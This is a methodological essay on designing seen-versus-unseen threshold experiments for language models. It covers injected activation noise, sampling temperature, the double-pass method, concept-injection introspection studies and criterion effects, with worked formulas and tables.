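An amount of noise that barely affects one model can ruin another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found a usable range for each of eight language models. They showed a model two sentences, disturbed the activations at one of them in every layer, and asked which sentence was perturbed. The range starts at the last noise level before the answers began to change and ends at the last level before accuracy on easy comprehension questions fell below 95%. For Gaussian noise, the range was 0.001 to 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B and 0.14 to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B, so the smallest usable amount in the second model is 35 times the largest in the first.

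One remedy is to scale the noise to the activations it disturbs. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does this during training, using the spread of values in each list of activations.

The language models could also report the noise. Fornasiere and colleagues showed them a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise levels, most answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time for bell-curve noise and 66% for dropout. No model answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise had not simply made them say "yes" to everything.

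If a detection experiment asks whether the model noticed anything unusual, added noise becomes a second stimulus. The experimenter should ask about the content of the passage instead, and can reuse a trial's seed to build a matching catch trial with the same noise and no clues. If the model still reports the concept, the noise alone was enough to produce the report. Very small noise may avoid the problem, because a slight disturbance can change whether the model detects a stimulus right at the threshold.

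### Matching consistency with a double pass

Matching the hit rate is not enough to choose a noise size within the usable range. Suppose two networks each find the hidden concept in half of 100 different texts. Network A has very little noise, so it always succeeds on the same 50 texts and always fails on the others. Network B has a lot of noise, so it succeeds on every text about half the time. The hit rates are equal, but only network B supplies seen and unseen trials of the same text.

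Running all the texts a second time distinguishes the two networks, because network A gives the same answer on 100% of them and network B on about 50%. This is the double-pass method, which vision researchers use to measure noise inside an observer. They show the observer a set of different stimuli, usually each with its own random visual noise, and then repeat exactly the same set. If the answer to a stimulus changes, the cause must be in the observer.

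Let k be the size of the internal noise divided by the size of the variation between stimuli. If both follow bell curves and the answers divide evenly between two options, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

½ + arcsin(1/(1 + k²))/π.

An observer with no internal noise gives the same response every time a trial is repeated. Agreement is 67% at k = 1 and falls towards 50% as k grows.

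Burgess and Colborne applied the method to people in 1988. According to Lu and Dosher (1999), Burgess and Colborne could explain their data only with internal noise about 0.6 to 0.8 times as large as the noise added to the stimuli. The formula gives 76% agreement for a ratio of 0.6 and 71% for a ratio of 0.8. This internal noise was multiplicative, meaning it grew with the noise in the stimulus, so a fixed amount of additive noise would not imitate it well.

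Human consistency depends on the task and the person, so no single value can serve as the target. *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, for example, reports a double-pass experiment in which 21 patients and 21 healthy controls judged the tilt of 201 noisy striped patches twice. The experimenter should take the target from people doing a task as similar as possible to the network's.

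The experimenter has three settings to adjust and three numbers to match. The size of the noise mainly sets the consistency, the strength of the stimulus mainly sets the hit rate, and the criterion sets the false-alarm rate. For a language model, the criterion can be the margin by which the logit for "yes" must exceed the logit for "no". Adjusting one setting also slightly changes the other two numbers, so the experimenter has to repeat the adjustments.

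A double pass is less informative when every trial uses the same stimulus. If the noise is independent from trial to trial and the hit rate is p, any two trials agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which depends only on the hit rate. Agreement above this level between neighbouring trials would show that some of the internal state had carried over from one to the next, which could help to decide how long the injected noise should last.

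### RTNet and other noisy networks

The best-known comparison between a noisy network and people's choices uses RTNet, which Rafiei and colleagues published in 2024. RTNet solves the problem of uneven weight noise with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. It draws a new set of weights from these ranges, processes the image, and adds the result to a running total for each possible answer. It repeats this until one total reaches a threshold. The number of repetitions serves as its response time.

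Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8, which appeared for 300 milliseconds under visual noise. Some images were easy and some difficult, and the instructions stressed either speed or accuracy. Each person saw 480 images twice, so the experiment was also a double pass. Rafiei and colleagues trained 60 copies of RTNet from different initial weights and adjusted the noise in the images until the network's accuracy matched the people's.

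People gave different answers to the same image on 36% of the pairs, and RTNet did so on 20%. Both changed their answers more often when the images were difficult or the instructions stressed speed. Three other networks that could also vary their response times never changed an answer when their settings stayed fixed. RTNet also predicted which images people would find hard. Its correlation with individual people's accuracy was 62.5% as high as the correlation obtained from the average of the other participants. For response times, it was 79.6% as high.

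The gap between 36% and 20% shows why the experimenter should match consistency as well as accuracy. At the same overall accuracy, RTNet's answers depended more on the particular image than people's did. Rafiei and colleagues could have closed the gap by making the weights more variable, but chose not to. They pointed out that some human variation comes from attention, arousal and the influence of earlier trials, which they had not modelled. Each of RTNet's passes through the image is independent of the one before, and only the running totals carry over.

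RTNet's task also differs from detection because a digit was present on every trial, and a wrong answer doesn't mean the stimulus was missed. The results show that noise inside a network can reproduce much of the variation in human choices, but not that noise produces some trials with access and others without it.

Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) later extended the model to confidence. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, they compared seven rules by which RTNet might turn its evidence into a rating from 1 to 4, using data from the same 60 people. The best rule based confidence on the difference in evidence between the two leading answers. But it predicted higher confidence when instructions stressed accuracy rather than speed (3.58 against 3.16), while people's ratings hardly changed (3.33 against 3.31). So a noisy network can match people's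 choices fairly well without reproducing how they judge their own evidence.

Other models produce similar behaviour through different mechanisms. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* also joins an image network to a process that accumulates evidence. Across 75 people, the correlation between the models and the participants was 0.99 for average response time and 0.91 for accuracy. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on a noisy discrimination task. The networks learned to trade speed for accuracy and to change their decisions when new information arrived. Since several mechanisms produce human-like choices, we can't tell from a good match in behaviour whether a model's variation arises in the same place as people's.

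### Whether injected noise is a fair substitute

The most obvious objection is that the experimenter can choose the network's miss rate by turning the noise up or down. Human experiments have a milder version of this problem. Eklund and colleagues adjusted their tones until listeners heard about half of them, but they did not change the noise in the listeners' brains. An experimenter testing a network can likewise set the noise using a double pass on one set of stimuli, keep it fixed, and then find the threshold for a different set by changing only the stimulus strength.

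Adding noise also yields testable predictions. If a network reports a concept on 50% of trials with four clues and 84% with five, the noise is about as large as the effect of one clue. A simple graded-evidence model with constant noise then predicts about 98% with six clues and 16% with three, figures the experimenter did not choose. Repeating the test with half and twice the noise would show whether the main result depends on the amount of noise.

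A second worry is that the network may not be robust to the noise. If it never met such noise in training, it may miss a stimulus because the noise has damaged its processing in general, and the miss would then be weak evidence about access. Control questions in the same runs, like Fornasiere and colleagues' comprehension tests, can help detect general damage. So can strong stimuli, which the network should still report nearly every time, as listeners did with the louder tones. These checks cannot exclude subtler damage that affects only faint stimuli.

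Training the network with noise changes the noise's effect, although it seems a more thorough solution. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) reports that deep networks trained with noise perform better at the same noise level. After training with additive noise shared between units, a deep network became almost insensitive to that kind of noise, so the noise would no longer produce misses. In *PRISM*, by contrast, a model trained on the same question with different noise and different valid answers learned to use the noise to select among the answers. In either case, the results would apply to the retrained network, not the original.

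A harder objection to answer is that independent random numbers lack the structure that arousal and attention give to a brain's fluctuations. An experimenter can add some structure. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, a single current stands for the chemical signals that control wakefulness. Raising this current let the simulated neurons fire in response to weak inputs that had not made them fire before, while stronger inputs made them fire at every level of the current. An experimenter could give a network a similar control that shifts many activations together and drifts slowly between trials. The experimenter could also record how a model's activations vary across ordinary, unrelated texts and draw noise with the same correlations. Both methods imitate the statistics of a structured state but lack the system that regulates that state in a brain.

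The main argument for injecting noise is that the source of a disturbance may have little effect on what it reveals. If a system has two stable states, any small push near the boundary between them should send it towards one or the other. If its response is graded, the same push should shift the response only a little. Dehaene and Changeux's simulations give this argument some support. They generated background activity from oscillations within the neurons, from random changes in the level at which neurons fire, or from both, and the full model behaved in much the same way each time. All three versions had the same loops between areas, though, so the comparison shows only that one mechanism for ignition works with different sources of variation.

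This argument justifies using noise to probe the network's mechanism, but not treating the noisy runs as the network's own seen and unseen trials. Language models normally run without noise added to their activations, so a miss that appears only with injected noise shows how the altered system behaves. Varying the earlier text doesn't have this problem, because models in ordinary use often process the same sentence in different contexts. If unrelated earlier texts and small injected disturbances both split responses to the same passage in the same way, the split is more likely to come from the network than from the method.

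## Using sampling temperature to produce different reports

An experimenter can also let the program that runs the network choose words at random. Language model services usually work this way, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. Sampling can make a model report a hidden concept on half of its runs without changing the text or the network.

The program divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax. A token with logit zᵢ then has the probability

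pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

If "yes" and "no" are the only likely tokens, the result depends only on the gap between their logits, z_yes − z_no:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)).

| Gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Lowering the temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely, and raising it brings both answers' probabilities closer to one half. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs choose the token with the highest logit instead.

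When the logits are equal, the answers split evenly at every temperature. Temperature changes only how steeply the probability rises around that point, where the slope is 1/(4T). A change of criterion would move the point. For example, if the experimenter subtracts a margin k from the logit for "yes", the answers split evenly when the original gap between the logits is k. Temperature therefore corresponds to the noise σ in the signal detection formula Φ((s − k)/σ), not to the criterion k.

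The hit rate alone can hide this. Suppose the gap is −1 for a text with clues and −3 for a text without them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raises hits from 27% to 38% and false alarms from 5% to 18%. A looser criterion would also raise both rates, but it would leave d′ about the same, whereas here d′ falls from 1.05 to 0.59. The measured criterion c also falls, from 1.14 to 0.61, because d′ and c both express distances in units of the noise, which grows with temperature.

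### Sampling as noise in the report

Drawing a token from these probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit and taking the highest total. For each token, the program would draw a random number U between 0 and 1, compute G = −ln(−ln U), and choose the token with the largest value of

zᵢ + T·Gᵢ.

Numbers computed in this way follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 1 and "no" a logit of 0, and the draws give G = 0.2 for "yes" and G = 0.9 for "no". At a temperature of 1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the answer is "yes". A temperature of 2 doubles the same draws, which makes the totals 1.4 and 1.8, so the answer is "no".

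The two procedures agree because −ln U has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Choosing the largest total means choosing the smallest value of (−ln Uᵢ)·e^(−zᵢ/T), which is the waiting time for an event that happens e^(zᵢ/T) times a minute on average. Among several such events, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

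With two tokens, only the difference between their noise values matters, and its standard deviation is about 1.81T. The noise enters after the last layer has produced the logits, so in the equation r = g(h, m) it belongs to m, the noise that affects only the report. The nearest human equivalent is decision noise, the variation in how an observer turns evidence into an answer.

If the experimenter restarts the random-number generator from the same seed before every trial, the program adds the same noise each time. The answer to a given text then stops varying, and the constant noise amounts to shifting the criterion, because every text with a gap above a certain value gets a "yes".

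### When the first token is the report

If the prompt asks for one word, the first token is the report, and the seen and unseen runs are identical until that token is sampled. A classifier trained on the activations up to that point would do no better than chance at telling seen runs from unseen ones, even with more runs or a more sensitive measure.

This result is not evidence for or against access, because the difference is zero whether the model has fully recognised the hidden concept but is uncertain how to answer, or has recognised nothing and is guessing.

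An experimenter who does find a difference should look for a mistake, most likely pooling different texts. Suppose a model answers "yes" to text A with probability 0.9 and to text B with probability 0.1, and the experimenter runs each text 50 times. On average, the "yes" group will contain 45 runs of A and 5 of B, and the "no" group will contain the reverse. Subtracting the group averages gives 0.8 times the difference between the two texts' activations, which has nothing to do with the random draws. Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average separately for each text gives zero. Recording the activations one position too late, when the context already includes the answer, would also create a difference.

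Sampling is unnecessary for one-word reports because a single forward pass gives the exact probability of "yes". An estimate from 100 sampled answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true probability is one half.

Sampling can also weaken an otherwise sound comparison. If injected noise makes the logit gap vary between runs, the reports partly reflect the network's internal state, but random draws mislabel some of the runs. When the gap has a standard deviation of 1.81 and the temperature is 1, the two sources of noise are equally large, and the difference in the gap between seen and unseen runs shrinks by about 30%. At a temperature of zero, the internal state alone would decide the report.

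### When the model writes before it answers

Many prompts let a model write anything from a sentence to several pages before it answers. Each sampled word becomes part of the context, so two runs that began identically may have quite different activations by the time the model answers, and comparing them can then show a difference.

In effect, report noise at one token becomes part of the prior state at the next. This variation has some advantages over injected noise, since it occurs in ordinary use and adds words the model was likely to write. But it comes after the model has read the stimulus. In a decoder-only transformer, later words cannot change the activations at earlier positions, so the passage has the same internal representation on every run. The runs differ in how the model uses that representation later. An experimenter who wants the variation to come before the stimulus can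 have the model write a few sentences before showing it the passage. The sampled text then provides a prior state, as unrelated earlier texts do.

The larger problem is that a model can learn about its own state by reading what it has written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the concept of amphitheaters into a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model first said no. It then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The second answer may have depended on the model reading its own words. Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspective only if the state influences it internally, without going through sampled text.

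To judge whether a difference in activations reflects access or just an earlier random choice, an experimenter has to start by finding the first token that differs between the runs, which is easy if they saved the text of every run. The runs have identical activations until their contexts contain different tokens, so their activations can't differ before the first differing token.

That token may not matter, though, because two runs can begin with different phrases and still be equally likely to reach either answer. The experimenter can measure how much it matters by cutting the text off after each token in turn, sampling perhaps 50 new continuations, and counting how many report the concept. Suppose, for example, that every run begins "The passage mentions" and continues with either "horns" or "a fence". If 90% of continuations after "horns" report a goat and only 10% after "a fence" do,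 the outcome depends largely on this choice. If the rate stays near 50% until the model writes "yes" or "no", the outcome depends on which of those words is sampled, and there is again nothing to compare beforehand.

In the goat example, a random choice causes the later difference in activations, which may in turn contribute to the report. The model may have recognised the goat on every run, with the random word determining only whether it said so. Or it may not have connected the clues until it read "horns" in its own answer. Because the activations before the choice are identical across runs, the experimenter can check once whether the goat was already available there, for example by testing whether the model could use it in a different kind of reasoning.

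As a further check, the experimenter runs a catch trial, placing the same opening, "The passage mentions horns", after a passage with no clues about a goat. If the model still reports a goat on most runs, the sampled words were enough to produce the report without the clues. If it rarely does, the original report also depended on the passage.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but may not make the answers identical. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking Qwen3-235B, an open language model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New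 York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which depends on the order of addition. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. The order can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. When Thinking Machines used operations that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time a server took to complete the same work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies changing batch sizes as the largest source of this variation, and describes how LMSYS built on the fix for SGLang, a program that runs language models.

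Unlike a random draw at the output, rounding differences arise during the forward pass. They count as internal noise, n, so the activations can differ slightly before the network produces an answer. A seen-versus-unseen comparison would therefore have differences to measure in principle, but rounding is still a poor source of trials for several reasons.

A rounding error can change the chosen token only when the top two logits are almost equal. The experimenter cannot choose the size of the error, and on a shared service cannot record or replay it. There are also fewer independent trials than runs, because runs whose batches contain the same requests have the same error. Since the batch depends on other users, the error may vary with the time of day and so be confounded with anything else in the experiment that does.

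Near-threshold experiments are especially vulnerable to this variation, because the experimenter deliberately adjusts a text until "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. If the model then gives a mixture of answers at temperature zero, the experimenter could mistake the server's rounding for a property of the model. It is safer to fix the batch, or use operations whose results don't depend on it, and then add noise of a known size.

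### Concepts injected into a model's activations

In the existing experiments closest to a seen-versus-unseen test, researchers insert a concept directly into a model's activations and test whether the model notices it. This resembles the monkey experiment in which van Vugt and colleagues stimulated the visual cortex with electrodes, since in both cases the stimulus bypasses the normal input. How close the resemblance is depends on what differed between the trials on which the model reported the concept and those on which it did not, which could be the concept itself, the strength of the injection, the prompt or the sampling.

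Lindsey's study, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tested 50 words. For each word, Lindsey asked a model to talk about it, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words to get a direction that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey multiplied the direction by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer, continuing while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the answer made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the thought correctly.

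At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. If the injection was too weak, the model usually denied it. If it was too strong, the model talked about the concept without recognising it as injected, or produced garbled text.

Strength matters, but at a fixed strength the concept and the sampling still vary. Lindsey sampled the answers in these comparisons at a temperature of 1 and gives several of the rates out of 50 trials, which suggests one answer per concept. The model could then reach the same 20% rate by reporting 10 of the 50 concepts every time and the others never, or by reporting each concept on a fifth of its runs. Running every concept twice would distinguish these cases, because the two answers would agree for all of the concepts in the first case and about 68%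 of them in the second.

Lindsey's other results suggest that detection depends on the concept. The model missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others, and it did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A difference in activations between successes and failures could therefore reflect a difference between the concepts, just as a comparison of heard trumpets with unheard violins could reflect the difference between the instruments.

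### How much depends on the concept

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, provide a better estimate of the concept's influence. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model, at the same layer and strength, and calculated a detection rate for each. The rate averaged 66.1% for the 242 concepts detected at least 32% of the time and 8.8% for the other 258. A linear model that used only the injected direction explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates.

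The team also swapped parts of these directions between often-detected and rarely detected concepts. Replacing one component of an often-detected concept's direction with that of a rarely detected one cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and the reverse swap raised it from 8.8% to 34.2%. Swapping everything except that component had effects of similar size. Much of the difference between reported and unreported trials therefore comes from differences between the stimuli.

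With an average detection rate of 66.1%, the same concept can still be detected on one run and missed on another. If the prompt, layer and strength stay the same, only sampling can cause the difference, and the runs are identical until the first sampled token.

Macar and colleagues found that training can also affect the report. They removed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests, in case the model had learned to deny having thoughts. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The team interprets this as a real ability that refusal had suppressed. Signal detection theory allows a narrower reading, in which only the criterion changed. If the original false-alarm rate was about 0.1%, which a limited number of control trials could easily miss, d′ would have been about 1.8 both before and after. In many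 of the earlier misses, the evidence would then have been present but below the model's criterion for reporting it.

The prompt's wording has a similar influence. The model still detected injections without false reports when it was told to be conservative or given another way to mention a concept. It made more false reports and fewer detections when the prompt described what an injected thought might feel like or didn't mention injection at all.

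### Detection without knowing the content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. For Qwen3-235B they used 15 layers and five strengths. The 61,575 trials amount to one answer for each combination of concept, layer and strength. Averaged over strengths, detection ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, but the model named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time.

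Qwen answered "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong identifications, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is. A "yes" in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model had access to the injected concept, just as a listener may notice that a sound changed without hearing which vowel was played.

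Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect detection. At many layers, the injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this bias toward "yes" was low, Qwen said on 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen answered "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these control questions, so the bias does not explain the whole effect at that layer.

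The sampling settings also limit what we can conclude from an absence of false reports. Lederman and Mahowald used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling set to 0.8, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 80%. When "no" alone has a probability of 80% or more, the program can never draw "yes". So if the first word decides the answer, a model could have up to a 20% probability of "yes" on control trials and still never make a false report. The number of control trials also limits the conclusion, since Qwen's result of no false reports in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

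In a later experiment, Lederman and Mahowald ran four more repetitions at selected layers and strengths, giving five answers for each concept. Only the sampling varied between repetitions, but the team used them to study the timing of the answers, not to compare activations. In many answers, the first token already made clear whether the model claimed a detection. Wrong concept names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at an early layer, and after about 43 when it was at a later one.

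When the first token settles whether the model claims detection, repeated runs are identical until that token is sampled, so an experimenter has no earlier difference to compare. The name of the concept usually comes after a dozen or more sampled words. Runs with correct and incorrect names will therefore differ internally before the name appears, but some of that difference will come from the words sampled before the name.

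Stopping the injection before the model starts to answer reduces this problem. When Lederman and Mahowald did so, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often at middle and late layers. Continued injection had evidently been pushing the model to say the word. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) take the same precaution by altering the activations on earlier text and sampling no tokens while the injection is active, so the model has no words written under the injection's influence to learn from.

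Another remedy is to replace the yes-or-no question with one about position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller models to identify the position, or to answer "none" if there was no injection. On the trials with an injection, all three did better than the 10% expected from guessing. A general tendency to report an injection cannot produce this result, because it would not lead the model to the right position. The trials still varied in concept and position, so this design improves the report but does not present the same stimulus repeatedly.

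### Disabling the heads that pass information on

For their version of the experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues injected a J-space direction while the model was reading the user's message. They started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. The most likely name was "elephant" without an injection, but with one, the model named the injected concept on most trials. The team tested 100 concepts at a range of strengths and measured the rank of the right word at the position where the name belonged. This rank comes from the logits, so it requires no sampling.

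Gurnee and colleagues then disabled some of the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token position to another. They used the weights to identify the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that most strongly and faithfully copy J-space directions. Disabling these "broadcast heads" reduced the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen heads in the same layers increased the rate slightly.

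General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. On ordinary text, disabling the broadcast heads changed the model's most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The report seems to depend on a particular route that carries information from the user's message to the answer.

This comparison keeps the concepts and the injection the same and varies whether the heads work. It is closer to comparing a healthy brain with one that has lost a connection than to comparing a listener's hits with the same listener's misses. It identifies something the report depends on, but doesn't explain why the intact model failed to report some of the injected concepts. Those failures could again come from the concepts, since the 100 directions may differ in how easily the heads copy them.

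The injected-concept method could support a closer imitation of the human experiment. The experimenter would choose one concept, adjust its strength until the logits for reporting and denying it were almost equal, and then keep the concept and strength fixed. The variation between trials would come from unrelated earlier text or injected noise, and the experimenter would read the answer from the logits at a fixed position. Every reported trial would have an unreported counterpart with the same injection, and any difference between them would exist before the model had written anything. Repeating this for many concepts would show whether the result holds beyond one word.

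## Comparing the seen runs with the unseen runs

Suppose an experimenter chooses a source of variation, such as injected noise, and records 400 runs of a network with the same faint stimulus. Half end in "yes" and half in "no". The difference between the two groups' average responses is hard to interpret, because whether a run ends in "yes" or "no" depends on the criterion as well as on the response to the stimulus.

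### How the criterion changes both groups

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, studied this problem in people. They call the method post hoc sorting because it groups trials only after the participant has answered. They simulated 10,000 trials with and without a signal, gave each trial a random amount of internal evidence, and sorted the trials by a strict or a loose criterion. The strict criterion kept doubtful trials out of the seen group, but it raised the average evidence in both the seen and unseen groups.

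For example, suppose the evidence averages 0 without a stimulus and 2 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Trials with a stimulus | Loose criterion (1.5) | Strict criterion (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share reported as seen | 69% | 31% |
| Average evidence, seen | 2.51 | 3.14 |
| Average evidence, unseen | 0.86 | 1.49 |

The strict criterion moves every trial with evidence between 1.5 and 2.5 from the seen group to the unseen group. These were the weakest seen trials, but they are stronger than every trial already in the unseen group, so both groups' averages rise. They make up 55% of the unseen group under the strict criterion, and the same observer, with the same evidence, would have reported them as seen under the loose criterion.

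To look for the effect in brain recordings, Fahrenfort and colleagues showed people a rapid stream of striped textures. On 75% of trials, one texture contained a square whose stripes ran at right angles to the background. In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button when they saw the square. In the second, 26 people rated their experience from 0 ("no experience") to 3 ("a clear experience") on the commonly used Perceptual Awareness Scale. People heard an unpleasant tone and paid a small fine after every miss in some parts of the experiment and after every false alarm in others.

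The fines changed the criterion (c) far more than sensitivity (d′). In the first experiment, c rose from −0.30 when participants were fined for misses to 0.73 when they were fined for false alarms, while d′ went from 2.12 to 2.39. The second experiment gave a similar result, although its participants were told to answer based only on what they experienced.

The team then trained classifiers to tell trials with a square from trials without one, using recordings from the other participants and ignoring the reports. When the team sorted the trials by report, the classifiers did better under the strict criterion at 266 and 430 milliseconds after the square, but not at 137. When the same trials were left unsorted, the criterion had no significant effect. A reviewer worried that sorting leaves unequal numbers of trials with and without a square, which could bias a classifier, but Fahrenfort and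 colleagues had trained the classifiers before sorting. They had also matched the number of trials between the two criteria, and the results were similar without the matching.

The effect appeared mainly in the unseen group in the first experiment and mainly in the seen group in the second. Further simulations suggested that this depends on sensitivity, which was higher in the first experiment. One likely reason is that a classifier's score cannot exceed 1, so a change in criterion can barely raise the scores of seen trials that are already close to 1. In the example above, the team's formula for turning differences in evidence into scores gives 0.96 and 0.99 for the seen trials under the two criteria, but 0.73 and 0.85 for the unseen ones.

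Sandberg and Overgaard, who have worked on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, disputed the conclusions in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*. They argue that researchers already knew that reports depend on a criterion, and that punishing particular answers could distort almost any psychological test. They consider nearly all comparisons of clearer with less clear experiences safe, because the criterion may change the size of a difference, but most studies only test whether there is one.

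In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues answer that nobody had shown the effect on both groups at once, or in brain recordings. They add that similar shifts occur without punishment, for example when targets become more or less common, and that acknowledging the problem doesn't remove it.

Both sides make a valid point that also applies to networks. Sandberg and Overgaard are right that a difference between seen and unseen trials can remain when the criterion changes. In the example, the difference is 1.65 under either criterion. But the example is graded, so a difference that remains under every criterion doesn't show that a system has two states.

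The criterion is easier to study in a network, where it can be a margin between the logits for "yes" and "no". The experimenter can sort the same saved runs at several margins and see which results hold. Rewording the prompt might also change the criterion, but it could change the activations too.

### Three systems at the threshold

The difference between the two groups is more informative if the experimenter also varies the size of the noise. Three simple systems illustrate this. Each receives a stimulus exactly at its threshold, plus noise x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

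- The graded system has the internal response h = x and reports the stimulus when h is above 0.
- The two-state system has h = 2 when x is above 0 and h = −2 otherwise, a jump of 4. It also reports the stimulus when h is above 0.
- The random reporter has h = x, like the graded system, but a coin toss decides its report.

All three report the stimulus on half of their runs. For the graded system with σ = 1, the seen runs are the upper half of a standard bell curve, whose height at x is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). To find their average, take the integral of xφ(x) from 0 upwards and divide by ½, the share of runs in that half. The integral equals φ(0), because the derivative of −φ(x) is xφ(x). The average is therefore

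2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

By symmetry, the unseen runs average −0.798, so the difference Δ is about 1.60. For noise of size σ, Δ is about 1.60σ. For the two-state system Δ is 4, the size of the jump, and for the random reporter it is 0.

| System | Δ, noise 1 | Δ, noise 0.5 | Spread of all runs, noise 1 | Spread of all runs, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two-state | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
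| Random reporter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Halving the noise halves the difference between seen and unseen runs in the graded system, because only the noise separates them. In the two-state system, the noise only determines which state a run ends in, so halving it leaves the distance between the states unchanged. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish the two systems, since a graded system with a noise of 2.5 would also give a difference of 4.

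The last two columns give the standard deviation of h over all the runs, without sorting them by report, so the criterion cannot affect this version of the check. These columns also distinguish the two-state system from the graded one. But the experimenter needs the reports to distinguish the graded system from the random reporter, because their internal responses are the same.

With 400 runs, the standard error of Δ in the graded system is about 0.06σ, so telling 1.60 from 0.80 requires no great number of runs. It does require some care in the measurement:

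- The difference must be in fixed units. If the experimenter divides it by the standard deviation of all the runs, as many measures of effect size do, it is 1.6 for the graded system and 2 for the two-state system whatever the noise, and the check no longer works. A classifier trained to separate seen from unseen runs has the same weakness. It could be perfect in both systems at every noise size, because the response fixes the report in both.
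- The hit rate should stay the same. In the graded system Δ is smallest when half of the runs are seen. It rises to 1.81σ when 16% are seen and to 2.43σ when 2% are.
- The reports should come from the logits, because sampling distorts the comparison more as the internal noise shrinks. With random report noise fixed at 1, halving the internal noise from 1 to 0.5 lowers Δ in the graded system from 1.13 to 0.36, which is much more than half.

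### Steep responses need very small noise

A smooth but very steep response can look like a jump. For example, a fourth system's response rises in a straight line from −2 to 2 as its input increases by only 0.1, and is flat on either side.

| Noise | Graded system | Steep system | Two-state system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.92 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.84 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 4 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 4 |
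| 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 4 |

With a noise of 1, nearly every run lands on one of the flat parts, and the steep system appears to have two states. Halving the noise hardly changes the result. The difference falls clearly only when the noise is smaller than the width of the rise, so that many runs land on the slope. The experimenter therefore has to keep halving the noise, and can conclude only that any rise is narrower than the smallest noise tested.

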